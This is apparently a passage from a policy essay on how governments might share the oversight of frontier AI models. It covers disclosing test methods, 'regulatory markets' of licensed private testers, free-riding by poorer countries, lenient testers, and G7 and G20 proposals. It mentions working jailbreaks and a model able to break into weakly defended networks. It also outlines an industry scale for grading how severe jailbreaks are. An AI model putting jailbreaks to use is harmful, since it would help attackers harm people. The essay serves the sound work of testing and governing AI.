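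Governments have good reasons to hide some findings, such as a working jailbreak or a route to a biological weapon, but not to hide everything. They could publish their methods, the dangers they tested for and the pass marks, and share the sensitive details privately. Callander and Harstad's argument that secrecy encourages testing has little force here, because the United States tests models to protect itself and would still have that reason if others read the results.

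Most governments with good information about a new model should use it to prepare rather than to ban the model, since a ban would protect them little. If AISI reports that a new model can break into weakly defended networks, a health ministry can speed up repairs to its hospitals' software without deciding anything about the model.

### Relying on richer countries' oversight

Jack Clark and the law professor Gillian Hadfield, who have described both the appeal and the danger of leaving oversight to others, propose "regulatory markets". Governments would decide what results they want, such as high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons, and license private companies to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these companies. A licensed company could work in many countries, and each government could decide which companies to accept.

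Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that a poorer country could benefit from free-riding on the oversight of others by accepting testers that richer countries had already examined. It would keep the legal right to stop accepting them. A country with few AI specialists might otherwise have no oversight at all.

If too many countries do the same, governments as a whole could invest too little. Clark and Hadfield (2019) warned of this free-riding problem in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, an earlier version of the proposal.

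An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a rich country can pay 25 for a round of tests that prevents harm worth 40 at home and 60 abroad. It runs the tests, and the rest of the world gains 60 without paying. A second round would also cost 25 but prevent harm worth only 15 at home and 45 abroad. The rich country won't pay for it, although the world would gain a net 35. If the 45 is spread evenly over nine poorer countries, each would gain 5 and none would pay 25 alone. A contribution of 3 from each would cover the cost and leave all nine better off.

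Free-riders are also exposed to the weaknesses of the regulator they rely on. Clark and Hadfield describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's staff do much of the certification of its aircraft. Inspectors were supposed to check that work, but one inspector responsible for nearly 400 people reviewed the work of only 9 in a year. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, belonging to airlines in Indonesia and Ethiopia, crashed in 2018 and 2019, so much of the harm from weak American oversight fell on people outside the US.

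Private testers would not solve this problem. A tester that wants a developer's business has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, so governments would have to check the testers. The incentive is especially strong for frontier models because there are so few developers, and a tester with two or three possible customers can't easily afford to lose one. Clark now works for Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate, but he and Hadfield state these problems plainly. They also accept that the scheme can't create political will, and that governments will struggle to control bad actors who use openly published model weights.

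### Proposals for sharing the work

Medical devices offer a precedent for sharing tests without agreeing on laws. From 1992, a group of regulators from rich countries tried to write common rules for devices, but it disbanded in 2011 without having achieved uniform practice. Under a later, much less ambitious programme, one licensed auditor inspects a manufacturer against the standards of every participating country where it sells, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept the report. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018.

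A similar arrangement for AI would let several governments use one thorough test, each with its own pass mark. Developers would have a reason to cooperate because they wouldn't have to repeat the work. A developer would also struggle more to influence every government overseeing the tester. But AI testers still disagree about what to measure, whereas manufacturers had settled standards to meet.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to try to settle one part of that argument by drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale considers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low for added ability because other models could do the same. A common scale would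 have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, though it would not have forced the government to agree. Companies shouldn't have the final word on such a scale, because a lenient one would spare them from withdrawing products.

Leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Such a club can discourage free-riding by giving access only to countries that contribute to testing. But Chatham House expects the scheme to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without. Attackers could then turn to the countries with the weakest defences. Members could reduce that danger without giving up much by publishing warnings for everyone and restricting only access to the models.

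Finland and Norway have backed a monitoring body for AI. A shared body could collect small contributions like those in the nine-country example and employ specialists whom no small country could afford alone. Besides money, the body would need access to models and test results. Developers could refuse this access unless a government with a large market supported the body. The EU is the most obvious candidate because of its new powers.

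Britain's proposal has the widest reach. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, so a G20 agreement would reach the countries whose decisions most affect other countries.

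Disclosure would help followers directly, and independent checks would increase the supply of tests if someone paid for them. American consent would be hard to get. Chatham House finds that the Trump administration prefers deals with individual countries to agreements among many, and a government that won't describe its testing framework to its own public is unlikely to describe it to the rest of the G20. Britain could start with a narrower request, that the host government state for each new frontier model which version its testers examined, how long they had, which dangers they looked for and which they could not rule out. Disclosing this would reveal no jailbreaks, and other countries could see where their own testers could add something new.
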